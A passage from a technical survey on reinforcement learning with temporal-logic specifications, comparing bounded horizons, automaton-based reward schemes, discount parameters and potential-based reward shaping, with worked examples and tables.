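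| G ¬fire | G≤H ¬fire | every run that satisfies the original satisfies the bounded version |
| G F charged | G≤100 F≤20 charged | neither implies the other |

If negations apply only to propositions, putting a bound on F or U strengthens a formula, and putting a bound on G weakens it. For "reach the goal", any run that succeeds within the deadline also satisfies the unbounded formula, so a policy's probability of satisfying the bounded formula is a lower bound on its probability of satisfying the unbounded one. The same is true of "reach the goal without touching anything bad", because the safety condition ends when the agent reaches the goal.

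For safety, the score is an upper bound on the true satisfaction probability, and it can be badly misleading. A policy that enters the fire with probability 0.001 at each step stays safe for 100 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 0.90, but its probability of staying safe forever is 0. Suppose a second policy burns the agent immediately with probability 0.15 and otherwise keeps it safe forever. This policy scores 0.85 on both the bounded and the unbounded formula. For any H up to 162, the bounded formula gives the first policy a higher score, so the agent chooses a policy with a true satisfaction probability of 0 over one with 0.85.

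A bounded "eventually" can also select a poor policy. If the only reliable route takes H+1 steps, the agent will prefer any shortcut with even a small chance of success. But the user can see that something is wrong, because the chosen policy has a low score. In the safety example, by contrast, the score is 0.90, and nothing in the first 100 steps reveals the problem.

A bounded version of a nested formula can be satisfied when the original is violated, and vice versa. A robot that charges every 20 steps until step 120 and then never again satisfies G≤100 F≤20 charged but violates G F charged. A robot that charges every 30 steps forever violates the bounded formula but satisfies the original. The score on the bounded formula is therefore no evidence of how likely a robot is to satisfy the original.

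### The horizon in the two-route example

The risky route reaches the goal in one step or not at all, so its score is 0.8 for every deadline. The patient route scores 1 − (1−p)ᴴ, where p is its chance of success per step:

| H | Patient route, p = 0.01 | Patient route, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.049 |
| 161 | 0.802 | 0.149 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.394 |
| 1,609 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 5,000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

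With p = 0.01, the patient route scores higher only if H is at least 161. With p = 0.001, H must be at least 1,609, and at that horizon the patient route scores higher by less than 0.0001. For small p, the threshold is roughly 1.6/p. A learner with tolerance ε may return either route while their scores differ by no more than ε, so it needs a somewhat longer horizon to guarantee returning the patient route. With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the patient route's score first exceeds the other's by more than ε at H = 189.

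So a designer who wants the bounded formula to select the same route as F goal has to know something about p, because for any H there is a patient route so slow that the bounded formula does not select it. With the bounded formula, a fixed number of samples is enough for the learner, but the designer has to choose H without the information about p that the learner lacked.

### Languages with a built-in horizon

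Henriques and colleagues wanted to check systems rather than control them. Their formula usually describes something bad, such as reaching an error state, and they ask whether its probability stays below a threshold θ whatever actions are taken. Exact methods work through the whole state space, which becomes impossible for large systems. They sample runs instead, so they need a formula whose truth can be determined from a finite run.

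Henriques and colleagues' algorithm searches for the policy that makes the bad event most likely. It starts by choosing actions uniformly at random and samples a batch of runs. For each action in each state, it computes what fraction of the runs that used it satisfied the formula, and it makes the actions with high fractions more probable in the next batch. After several rounds, it fixes the best action in each state and estimates the resulting probability of the bad event. If the estimate exceeds θ, the policy is a counterexample. If it doesn't, the search may have missed one, so the user repeats the search to gain confidence that none exists. They report that the method scales well and handles problems too large for the exact engine of PRISM, a standard model checker.

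The search covers only policies that ignore the clock. With a deadline, deterministic policies of this kind are not always enough to reach the maximum, contrary to what Henriques and colleagues say. In the two-route example with switching and H = 50, an agent that gambles with probability 0.1 at each step succeeds with probability 0.814. This is better than either deterministic policy that ignores the clock, but worse than the policy that watches the clock, which succeeds with probability 0.88. For θ = 0.85, the search would find no counterexample, although one exists.

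Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, built a language called SPECTRL for robot tasks. It has four constructs: "achieve b" (reach a state where b is true), "φ ensuring b" (carry out φ while b stays true), "φ₁; φ₂" (do one task and then the other) and "φ₁ or φ₂". Their example is a robot that has to reach q and then p while avoiding an obstacle O and keeping some fuel:

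achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0).

The formula contains no time bounds. The environment has a horizon T, which all the subtasks share. Yang and colleagues observe that one can treat T as part of the environment or as part of the user's specification, and that the problem is the same either way. With T fixed, every SPECTRL formula is finitary. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) states the converse, that every finitary formula has a SPECTRL equivalent. Its proof writes each acceptable sequence of H labels as a chain of H subtasks. This works for runs of exactly H states, since each subtask must take up one state. On a longer run, the agent could pause between subtasks and still complete the chain, so the equivalence seems to need a fixed run length too.

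Without T, the language belongs to a different class. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021), which introduced the DiRL learning method, interprets the same constructs over infinite runs, so "achieve b" becomes plain reachability and the PAC guarantee no longer holds.

The SPECTRL tool compiles a formula into an automaton, which tracks completed subtasks, and a reward, which gives partial credit for progress. Jothimurugan and colleagues report a success rate of at least 97% on every task in their benchmark. Their proof that partial credit leaves the optimal policy unchanged covers only deterministic environments, and they rely on experiments for random ones. The PAC result doesn't cover these tasks either, because it assumes finitely many states and the robots have continuous positions. The automaton has no step counter, so a policy that acts on the automaton's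 state can't take account of the time left unless the environment's state includes a clock.

Work on LTLf has mostly used it to generate rewards. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) consider an agent that learns its own task while an authority imposes rules on it. The agent and the authority may observe different features of the world, and the authority writes its rules in LTLf or the more expressive LDLf. Each rule comes with a reward, which the agent receives whenever the run so far satisfies the rule. The agent maximizes the discounted sum of its rewards, so it follows the rules as far as the rewards make this worthwhile. Yang and colleagues know of no LTL formula for which maximizing this sum would also maximize the probability of satisfying the formula.

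*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) extends LTLf so that a proposition can be a first-order formula about numbers or other data. To specify that a car must reach point A and then point B, the user writes inequalities such as (x − x_a)² + (y − y_a)² < r_a² directly into the formula. A solver checks at each step whether they hold, so nobody has to program a labelling function. However, the agent gets a reward only when it completes the whole formula, which may never happen by chance.

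Olivieri and colleagues combine two ways of generating extra training data. One, hindsight experience replay, relabels a failed run as if the state it reached had been the goal. The other, borrowed from reward machines, replays each experience as if the automaton had been in a different state. They tested the methods on four parking tasks, with 20 training runs for each. On the hardest task, only the combination learned a successful policy. They counted an episode as a success if the car reached the goal within the time limit. Although the formula has no deadline, a policy that always reached the goal but took longer than the limit would count as a failure.

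### Strengthening a specification on purpose

A time bound on "eventually" makes the task harder to satisfy but easier to learn. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) makes the same trade-off without deadlines. Its system, AutoSpec, replaces a SPECTRL formula that an agent has failed to learn with a *refinement*, meaning that any run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the original.

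AutoSpec first turns the formula into a graph. Each vertex is a region of states, and each edge is a task of getting from one region to the next without leaving a safe set. A learning algorithm trains a separate policy for each edge. Where a policy succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec samples its runs and tries four repairs in order:

1. It shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and removes from the safe set the places where runs failed.
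2. It adds a waypoint, built from the midpoints of successful runs.
3. It shrinks the starting region to the side from which runs tend to succeed.
4. It adds a detour through another region that already leads to the target.

Ambadkar and colleagues designed a test for each failure that these repairs address, mostly in grids of nine rooms:

| Problem in the original specification | Success before | Success after |
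|---|---|---|
| The target region includes a trap | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path runs through a dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting states can't reach the goal | 40% | 80% |

In a larger environment with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from almost 0 to about 60%. With randomized walls and target regions, DiRL reached about 60% with AutoSpec but stalled at 20% without it. The extra training increased the running time from about 240 to 390 seconds.

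AutoSpec failed on the 100-room task when used with another learning algorithm, LSTS. LSTS spreads its exploration over all the edges at once, so it produced no successful runs for several of them. AutoSpec needs successful runs to build a repair, so it can only improve a policy that already works some of the time.

The published AutoSpec algorithm keeps a repair only if the edge's success rate then exceeds a threshold, which Ambadkar and colleagues set at 99%. All the success rates in the table are below 99%, so the experiments appear to have accepted smaller improvements.

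Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the refined formula also satisfies the original, but they don't guarantee that refinement preserves the best policy. Suppose AutoSpec sampled the two-route example before any run on the patient route had succeeded. A waypoint built from those runs would lie on the risky route. Requiring the agent to pass through it would be a valid refinement, but would cap the satisfaction probability at 0.8. Refinement also doesn't restore the PAC guarantee, because a refined "reach this region" without a fixed horizon is still a reachability goal. SPECTRL is a finitary fragment of LTL, as Ambadkar and colleagues call it, only when the horizon is fixed.

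### Choosing H

Some tasks have a natural deadline, such as the life of a battery or the end of a shift. For others, *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes finding a suitable cut-off during learning by checking the formula and its negation at the same time. At step H, a run has reached the goal, has lost all chance of reaching it, or is still undecided. Cutting off at H can change a policy's satisfaction probability by at most the probability that a run is still undecided, so H is long enough once this probability is small. To measure it, however, the learner has to recognise when a run has lost all chance. This is hard because, until a run succeeds, a dead end looks the same as a route that needs many attempts, each with a tiny chance of success.

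No robot runs forever, so a finite horizon can cover the whole period the user cares about. If a warehouse robot works eight-hour shifts and makes ten decisions per second, "never hit a person" applies to 288,000 steps per shift. With H = 288,000, the bounded formula expresses what the user wants for that shift, and the errors described above don't arise. The impossibility theorem no longer applies either, but such a long horizon is less helpful in practice because the number of samples needed grows with H.

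The two environments with one rare exit show how fast it must grow at least. With the formula F≤H h, a policy's scores in the two environments add up to the probability v that the agent leaves the start state within H steps. If v is greater than 2ε, no policy is ε-optimal in both, and the learner has to see an exit. Setting p so that v is only just above 2ε turns the earlier lower bound into

N ≥ H · log(2δ) / log(1−2ε), approximately.

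For ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 22H samples, or roughly 1,100 for a 50-step task and 6.3 million for the eight-hour shift. The upper bound for ORLC grows much faster, with terms in H³ and H⁴. The infinite-horizon result is the limit of this growth, and a long but finite deployment already has much of the same difficulty.

For the robot to have a 90% chance of completing the shift without an accident, its chance of an accident must be below about 1 in 2.7 million per step. But if a designer trains and tests it with H = 100 to save samples, a policy that has an accident every 1,000 steps on average, or once every 100 seconds, would score 0.90.

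## Building rewards from an automaton

A deadline makes a formula learnable because nothing after step H counts. According to Alur and colleagues, most research in this area instead keeps the automaton for the original formula and rewards the agent when the automaton accepts. The rewards depend on a parameter just below 1, such as a discount factor. If the parameter is close enough to 1, an agent that maximizes its rewards should also maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. How close it has to be depends on the environment.

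### From a formula to Q-learning

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) set out a complete procedure of this kind in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It starts with a program that translates the formula into an LDBA. For the pendulum's goal, F G up, three states are enough:

| Current state | Reads "up" | Reads "not up" | Optional jump |
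|---|---|---|---|
| swinging (start) | swinging | swinging | to holding |
| holding (accepting) | holding | failed | none |
| failed | failed | failed | none |

The automaton visits "holding" infinitely often only if it jumps there at some point and the pendulum never falls afterwards.

In the product MDP, the jump is an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. By jumping, the agent is guessing that the pendulum will stay up from then on. It can't undo the jump, but if the pendulum falls, the agent can wait longer before jumping in the next training episode.

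Adding the choices as actions doesn't work for every nondeterministic automaton. For example, an automaton might have to jump to "expect heads" or "expect tails" before a coin toss, and accept if the jump was right. Either outcome has a matching jump, so the automaton accepts every run and the satisfaction probability is 1. But an agent that has to choose the jump before the toss is right only half the time. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, call an automaton "good for MDPs" if no MDP produces this gap. Standard translations from LTL produce LDBAs with this property.

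The agent then learns on the product with Q-learning. After taking action a in product state x and reaching state x′, it updates its estimate Q(x, a) of the action's value:

Q(x, a) ← (1−α) Q(x, a) + α [R(x) + Γ(x) · max Q(x′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, α is a learning rate, R(x) is the reward in state x, and Γ(x) is the discount factor there. The learner never estimates the transition probabilities and doesn't need to know which transitions are possible. The designer only has to choose R and Γ.

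The papers usually state their results for ω-regular objectives, which are the goals a Büchi automaton can express. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that these objectives strictly generalize LTL.

### A fixed reward for every accepting visit

The obvious choice is to pay the same reward at every accepting state and use one discount factor throughout. Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind for LDBAs in 2018. Its weakness is that the total reward depends on how often the automaton accepts, while the formula only requires that it never stop accepting. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) illustrate the difference in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with two policies that we can apply to the robot that must recharge again and again (G F charged):

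- The *steady policy* charges the robot on every tenth step, forever. Its satisfaction probability is 1.
- The *gambling policy* has a 50% chance of parking the robot on the charger for good and a 50% chance of locking it out forever. Its satisfaction probability is 0.5.

With a reward of 1 per charging step and γ = 0.99, the steady policy earns about 9.6 and the gambling policy earns 50. A larger reward scales both totals equally. Raising γ doesn't help either, because the steady policy collects a reward on a tenth of the steps and the gambling policy on half, on average. The agent therefore prefers the wrong policy for every reward and every discount factor.

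In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt at model-free learning of LTL goals, also using penalties. They translated the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a list of pairs, each with a set of bad transitions and a set of good ones. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the bad transitions eventually stop and the good ones recur forever. Sadigh and colleagues built a separate reward function for each pair, penalizing bad transitions and rewarding good ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then one of these functions leads the agent to such a policy, given a high enough discount factor and a large enough penalty. Hahn and colleagues showed that this claim does not always hold.

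Bozkurt and colleagues trace the failures to automata with several pairs and to regions where the agent can stay forever without satisfying the formula. The formula "end up in a for good, or end up in b for good" (F G a ∨ F G b) illustrates the problem with several pairs. Suppose a coin toss puts the agent in room a or room b, and from either room it can leave for a dead end. Staying satisfies the formula with probability 1. But the reward function for a gives the same penalty in room b as in the dead end, so an agent in room b has no reason to stay there. The function for b has the same defect in room a. In *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Hahn and colleagues proved that no scheme that assigns rewards directly on a Rabin automaton, without extra memory, is correct in general.

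### Ending the run in a winning sink

A Büchi automaton has accepting transitions but no bad ones, and Hahn and colleagues used this to turn the formula into a reachability goal, in which the agent tries to reach a new winning sink state. Whenever the automaton takes an accepting transition, the run ends in the sink with probability 1−λ and otherwise continues as before.

A run with k accepting visits reaches the sink with probability 1−λᵏ, and a run that accepts infinitely often reaches it with probability 1. The steady charging policy therefore scores 1 and the gambling policy 0.5 for every λ, which are their true satisfaction probabilities. The scores in the two-route example are also correct for every λ. The automaton accepts on every step once the agent is at the goal, so the patient route scores 1 and the risky route 0.8.

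The score is too high for policies that accept for a while and then fail. In the table below, one policy makes five accepting visits and then always fails. Another has a 0.001 chance of permanent failure after each visit, so it eventually fails with probability 1. Both have a satisfaction probability of 0. A third policy accepts forever with probability 0.3 and otherwise never accepts.

| λ | Fails after five visits | 0.001 chance of failure after each visit | Satisfies the formula with probability 0.3 |
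|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.410 | 0.991 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.226 | 0.981 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.049 | 0.910 | 0.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.3 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.091 | 0.3 |

At λ = 0.9 the agent prefers the policy that fails after five visits. It chooses the third policy instead only if λ⁵ exceeds 0.7, so λ must be above about 0.931. For it to choose the third policy over the one with rare failures, λ must be above about 0.9996. The rarer the failures, the higher λ must be, so a designer who doesn't know how rare they are can't work out how high to set it.

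The choice of λ matters only when no policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1. For any λ, a policy reaches the sink with probability 1 exactly when it satisfies the formula with probability 1, so if such a policy exists, every policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the sink also satisfies the formula with probability 1. For other environments, Hahn and colleagues prove that every λ from some threshold λ₀ below 1 up to 1 gives an optimal policy for the formula.

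A high λ delays the reward. At λ = 0.9999, a successful run makes 10,000 accepting visits on average before it ends in the sink, so training needs very long episodes. In their 2020 paper, Hahn and colleagues therefore give a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, whether or not the run ends there. The expected total is the probability of reaching the sink divided by 1−λ, so the ranking of policies stays the same. At λ = 0.9, the policy that fails after five visits still ranks higher, with an expected total of 4.10, than the policy with satisfaction probability 0.3, which has an expected total of 3.

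The agent can get the same expected total without the sink by earning 1 for the first accepting transition, λ for the second, λ² for the third, and so on. Hahn and colleagues call this a biased discount because it applies only when the agent earns a reward. The rewards arrive earlier than with the sink, but the agent still gets no guidance until it reaches its first accepting transition.

Bozkurt and colleagues object that Q-learning can converge to wrong values when waiting is not discounted. For example, the trap on the risky route gives no reward and leads only to itself, so without discounting, each update leaves its value unchanged. If training starts with all estimates at 1, the trap's estimate stays at 1, and the risky route looks as good as certain success.

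Starting the estimates at 0 fixes this example but not all others. Suppose the agent also has an "idle" action at the start that leaves it where it is, and its first few attempts on the risky route all succeed. The estimate for that route rises towards 1, and so does the estimate for idling, since the agent could idle now and take the route later. Further attempts bring the risky route's estimate down to 0.8, but nothing brings down the estimate for idling. An agent that then picks the action with the highest estimate may idle forever.

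### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme discounts every step, but more heavily in accepting states. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1−γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In any other state, it receives no reward and the discount factor is γ, which is much closer to 1.

An agent that stays in accepting states forever earns (1−γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. With γ = 1, a run with k accepting visits would earn 1−γ_Bᵏ. This is Hahn and colleagues' score with γ_B in place of λ, so the two methods differ only in how they discount steps outside accepting states. Alur and colleagues show how to implement such a scheme with one discount factor: the learner uses γ everywhere, ends the run after an accepting state with probability 1−γ_B/γ, and rescales the rewards to match. Bozkurt and colleagues' method is thus equivalent to combining a sink with ordinary discounting.

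The gap between γ and γ_B determines how rarely the automaton may accept before the score drops. If the two were equal, a policy that accepts every n steps would score about 1/n for γ near 1, and the gambling policy would win again. In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these values, a robot that is certain to keep charging at regular intervals has the following score, measured from a charging step:

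| Steps between charges | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.911 |
| 1,000 | 0.504 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 |

The true satisfaction probability is 1 in every row. If charging takes much more than 1,000 steps, the agent again prefers the gambling policy, which scores 0.5. The scores approach the satisfaction probabilities as γ and γ_B approach 1, provided γ approaches 1 so much faster than γ_B that (1−γ)/(1−γ_B) tends to 0.

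The score undervalues slow success when γ is too low and overvalues temporary success when γ_B is too low. For example, with γ_B = 0.99, an agent that visits an accepting state on every step but has a 0.001 chance of failing permanently after each visit scores about 0.91, although its probability of satisfying the formula is 0. Hahn and colleagues' score can overvalue temporary success but doesn't undervalue slow success.

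In the two-route example, only γ matters, because the agent stays in accepting states after it reaches the goal. Apart from a factor γ that both routes share, the risky route scores 0.8 and the patient route scores

p / (1 − (1−p)γ),

where p is the patient route's chance of success per step. For p = 0.01, the patient route scores higher only if γ is above about 0.9975. For p = 0.001, γ has to exceed about 0.99975. In general, 1−γ has to be less than roughly p/4. Even γ = 0.99999 selects the risky route if p is below about 0.00004, which corresponds to an average wait of 25,000 steps.

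Hahn and colleagues present their biased discount as an improvement on this scheme because it has one parameter instead of two. It also ranks the two routes correctly at any setting. But it removes the discount on waiting steps, and that discount ensures that Q-learning has a single set of values to converge to.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their method on two grids of 20 cells. The robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. In one task, it had to settle in a safe cell labelled a or b without entering a cell labelled c. The LDBA had 4 states, so the product had 80 states. After 100,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, the robot had learned to take a longer route that succeeds with probability 1 instead of the shortest route, on which it had a 20% chance of slipping into an unsafe cell.

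The second task was a nursery patrol, with an LDBA of 47 states and a product of 940 states. The robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, stay out of a danger zone, and fetch an adult if it woke the baby. The learned policy took the robot back and forth between the baby and the charger while the baby slept, and by the shortest path to the adult when the baby was awake. These results show that the method can handle a long specification with several conditions, but they are a weak test of the choice of discount factors because no probability in either grid was smaller than 0.1.

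### Learnable settings and correct settings

For each environment, there is a threshold γ′ such that every γ above it makes the reward-maximizing policy optimal for the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues prove this by considering only memoryless policies on the product. There are finitely many of these, so there is a smallest non-zero difference d between the satisfaction probabilities of any two. As γ approaches 1, every policy's score approaches its satisfaction probability. Once every score is within less than d/2 of its limit, a policy with a lower satisfaction probability than the best one also has a lower score. The threshold therefore depends on d and on how fast the scores converge, and both depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

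Alur and colleagues point out the same problem with Hahn and colleagues' λ, and say that practitioners pick a large default value. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls existing methods impractical, partly because they need so many samples and partly because it is unclear how to choose these parameters. The two problems are related, since choosing a value very close to 1 to be safe makes learning slower.

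Yang and colleagues call such objectives "LTL-in-the-limit" because the optimal policy is guaranteed to be optimal for the formula in every environment only in the limit of the parameters. A finite setting is enough for a particular environment, but no single setting is enough for all environments. With γ and γ_B fixed below 1, Bozkurt and colleagues' objective passes the continuity test, so it is PAC-learnable although the formula generally isn't. At γ = 0.99999, the horizon for an error of 0.01 is about 460,500 steps.

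Yang and colleagues also say that the same kind of proof covers the other schemes, including Hahn and colleagues'. That seems to require a discount on waiting steps, which the sink construction by itself doesn't have. For F h in the two environments with one rare exit, the probability of reaching the sink equals the satisfaction probability for any λ, so the impossibility proof applies unchanged. The biased discount has the same problem. The sink preserves the preference for the patient route but has no PAC guarantee, while Bozkurt and colleagues' discounting has the guarantee but can reverse the preference.

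### What a translation can't do

A better-designed reward might avoid the threshold. Alur and colleagues formalized this idea as an *optimality-preserving translation*, which produces a reward objective from the states, actions, start state, labels and formula, without using the transition probabilities. Whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the rewards must also be optimal for the formula.

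The rewards may come from a reward machine, which is a finite automaton that reads the run and pays a reward on each transition. This allows rewards to depend on the past. Alur and colleagues proved that even so, no such translation exists from reachability to discounted rewards. Their environment offers a quick action and a slow one:

1. At first, all transitions are certain. The quick action leads to the goal, and the slow action leads to a waiting state that the agent never leaves. The rewards must therefore favour the quick action by some margin.
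2. Because of discounting, the first t steps determine almost all of the total reward, for some t.
3. Now change the probabilities slightly. The waiting state leads to the goal so rarely that the agent almost certainly stays there for t steps, and the quick action fails very occasionally.
4. The expected rewards have barely changed, so they still favour the quick action. But the slow action now reaches the goal with probability 1 and the quick action doesn't.

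Each step of the argument holds for a reward that depends on the entire history, so more memory doesn't help. The argument also works for safety. The theorem only rules out a discount factor chosen before the probabilities are known, so it is consistent with the thresholds of Bozkurt and colleagues.

Designers can also modify the environment, as Hahn and colleagues do by adding a sink. Alur and colleagues call a construction *step-wise* if each step in the modified environment uses at most one step in the real one, so that a learner can simulate it without knowing the transition probabilities. Because a learner usually finds only a near-optimal policy, they also require that for every ε there is an ε′ such that any ε′-optimal policy for the rewards is ε-optimal for the formula. They prove that no step-wise construction from safety formulas to discounted rewards meets this requirement.

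The proof uses the earlier fire example, in which an error of 0.001 in the transition probabilities reverses the best action. A step-wise construction modifies the true environment and the slightly wrong one in the same way, so the modified environments also differ only slightly. Discounted rewards are stable under such errors, so a policy that is optimal in one modified environment is near-optimal in the other. If the construction worked, translating this policy back would give one that is optimal for the formula in one original environment and near-optimal in the other, but no such policy exists. The paper leaves open whether a construction could work if it may take any number of real steps for each simulated one, though a single simulated step could then take arbitrarily long.

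### Average rewards

The negative results for discounted rewards arise because discounting shrinks delayed rewards. A finite delay doesn't change the long-run average reward per step, or *limit-average reward*. For F goal, a reward machine with two states is enough. It gives a reward of 0 on every step until the agent reaches the goal and 1 on every step afterwards. The patient route is certain to average 1, and the risky route has an expected average of 0.8, so each route's expected average equals its satisfaction probability. For G ¬fire, the machine gives 1 on every step until the agent enters the fire and 0 from then on. Both machines work in every environment.

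Recurrence is harder to reward. Alur and colleagues show that no single machine that reads only the labels can represent G F b in all environments. A machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever b is true fails for the same reason as a fixed reward at accepting states, since it rewards frequency. A machine with more states could keep giving reward for, say, 100 steps after each b, but with finitely many states it can't distinguish a very long gap between two b's from a gap that never ends. Some run on which b recurs every million steps will then receive hardly more reward than a run on which b stops. The agent will therefore prefer a policy that makes b true on every step but has a small chance of total failure to one that always produces the run with long gaps.

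This result left open whether a machine designed for a particular environment's states and actions could work. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* that it can, for every LTL formula. They first proved that such a machine needs memory. For example, suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then stays away has the same long-run average reward as one that never visits, so no such reward can separate the two, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. A machine that counts visits can separate them by giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one.

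Their construction is easiest to follow when the learner knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a charger and must satisfy G F charged. In the hall it can either walk to the charger or idle. The two places form an *end component*, a set of states in which the agent can stay forever and move from any state to any other. A run that keeps returning to both places satisfies the formula. But if every step in the component earned a reward of 1, an agent could idle in the hall forever and get the maximum reward without ever charging.

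Le and colleagues therefore select smaller components in which each state has just one permitted action. In the example, these actions are "walk to the charger" in the hall and "return" at the charger. The machine gives an average reward of 1 only to runs that eventually commit to such a component. An agent that follows the permitted actions then has to keep visiting accepting states, and it earns 1 on every step, however many steps lie between charges. The full construction doesn't require knowledge of which transitions are possible. This is compatible with the result of Alur and colleagues because the machine reads the environment's states and actions as well as its labels.

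A correct translation is useful only if the agent can learn to maximize average rewards. Earlier convergence proofs relied on assumptions that don't hold in many of the environments this translation produces. Under a single policy, different runs can settle in different regions and never leave them, just as the risky route can end at the goal or in the trap. Le and colleagues prove convergence without such assumptions for an algorithm that approximately solves a sequence of discounted problems, with γ approaching 1.

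The two-route example shows how this avoids the need to know the threshold. Suppose stage k uses γ = 1−10⁻ᵏ. The patient route's scores, again without the shared factor γ, are:

| Stage | γ | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The risky route scores 0.8 at every stage. The learner switches to the patient route at stage 3 if p = 0.01 and at stage 4 if p = 0.001. Since γ eventually passes every threshold below 1, the learner finds the right route without knowing the threshold.

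Le and colleagues thereby answered the question that Alur and colleagues had left open, by showing that a learner can converge in the limit to optimal policies for every LTL formula. The learner still can't tell which stage it needs. At stage 3 with p = 0.001, it would choose the risky route and couldn't tell from the rewards that the next stage reverses the choice. Average rewards have no PAC guarantee in general either, because they represent the formula exactly and so are just as sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities.

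## Shaping rewards by progress through the automaton

The rewards in the previous section arrive only when the automaton accepts, and an untrained agent may take a long time to reach acceptance. Suppose a robot has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach the exit, in that order. If random exploration completes each stage in 5% of the episodes that get to it, the robot completes all three in one episode out of 8,000 on average. Until the first success, every reward is 0, and Q-learning has no basis for preferring one action to another.

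The automaton, however, records each completed stage. An agent rewarded for each stage would receive its first reward after about 20 episodes. If it then repeated each completed stage reliably, it would complete the second after about 20 more episodes and the third after another 20. That is about 60 episodes instead of 8,000, although the actual reduction depends on how quickly the agent learns each stage. Adding extra rewards to guide learning is called *reward shaping*, and it risks changing which policy is best.

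### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an agent that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent earned a reward whenever it moved closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off, so it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

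Bonuses for progress through an automaton can fail in the same way. Suppose a robot must at some point stay on a charging pad for three steps in a row, F (pad ∧ X pad ∧ X X pad). The automaton counts consecutive steps on the pad and goes back to 0 when the robot leaves. The designer pays 1 for each advance, plus 1 when the automaton accepts and the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, a robot that stays on the pad earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² · 2, or about 3.95. A robot that steps on and off the pad forever advances on every second move and earns

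1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.

The agent will therefore learn to step on and off the pad and never complete the task.

### Why differences of potential cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state q a number Φ(q), its *potential*. A step from q to q′ then earns the extra reward

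γΦ(q′) − Φ(q).

In the charging example, let Φ be the automaton's count. Stepping onto the pad earns 0.99 · 1 − 0 = 0.99. Stepping off earns 0.99 · 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.99 after one step of discounting, so the loop earns 0 in total.

The same cancellation happens on every run. Over T steps, the extra rewards add up to

γΦ(q₁) − Φ(q₀) + γ[γΦ(q₂) − Φ(q₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(q_T) − Φ(q₀).

Each potential in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms carry the same discount, so they cancel. As T grows, γᵀ tends to 0, and the total tends to −Φ(q₀). Every policy starts in the same state, so shaping adds the same constant to the expected reward of every policy. The best policy therefore remains the best, and any policy within ε of it remains within ε.

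The argument works equally well for potentials on environment states or on product states. Conversely, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or multiplying them all by a positive number may lead to a suboptimal policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, the expected reward of the best policy from each state. With this potential, the agent could identify the best action from a single step. A designer who knew this function would not need learning, but a rough estimate can still help.

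Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials as its initial Q-values. The potentials therefore act as a first guess about which states are promising, which experience gradually corrects.

### Where the cancellation can fail

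The proof needs the last term, γᵀΦ(q_T), to vanish. If an episode ends after finitely many steps, the potential has to be 0 at the end, or the agent keeps a bonus for wherever it happened to stop. Suppose a robot must pick up a key and then reach the exit, the potential is the number of stages completed, acceptance pays 1 and γ is close to 1. The robot has two options:

- With the first, it always picks up the key and then falls into a pit, which ends the episode.
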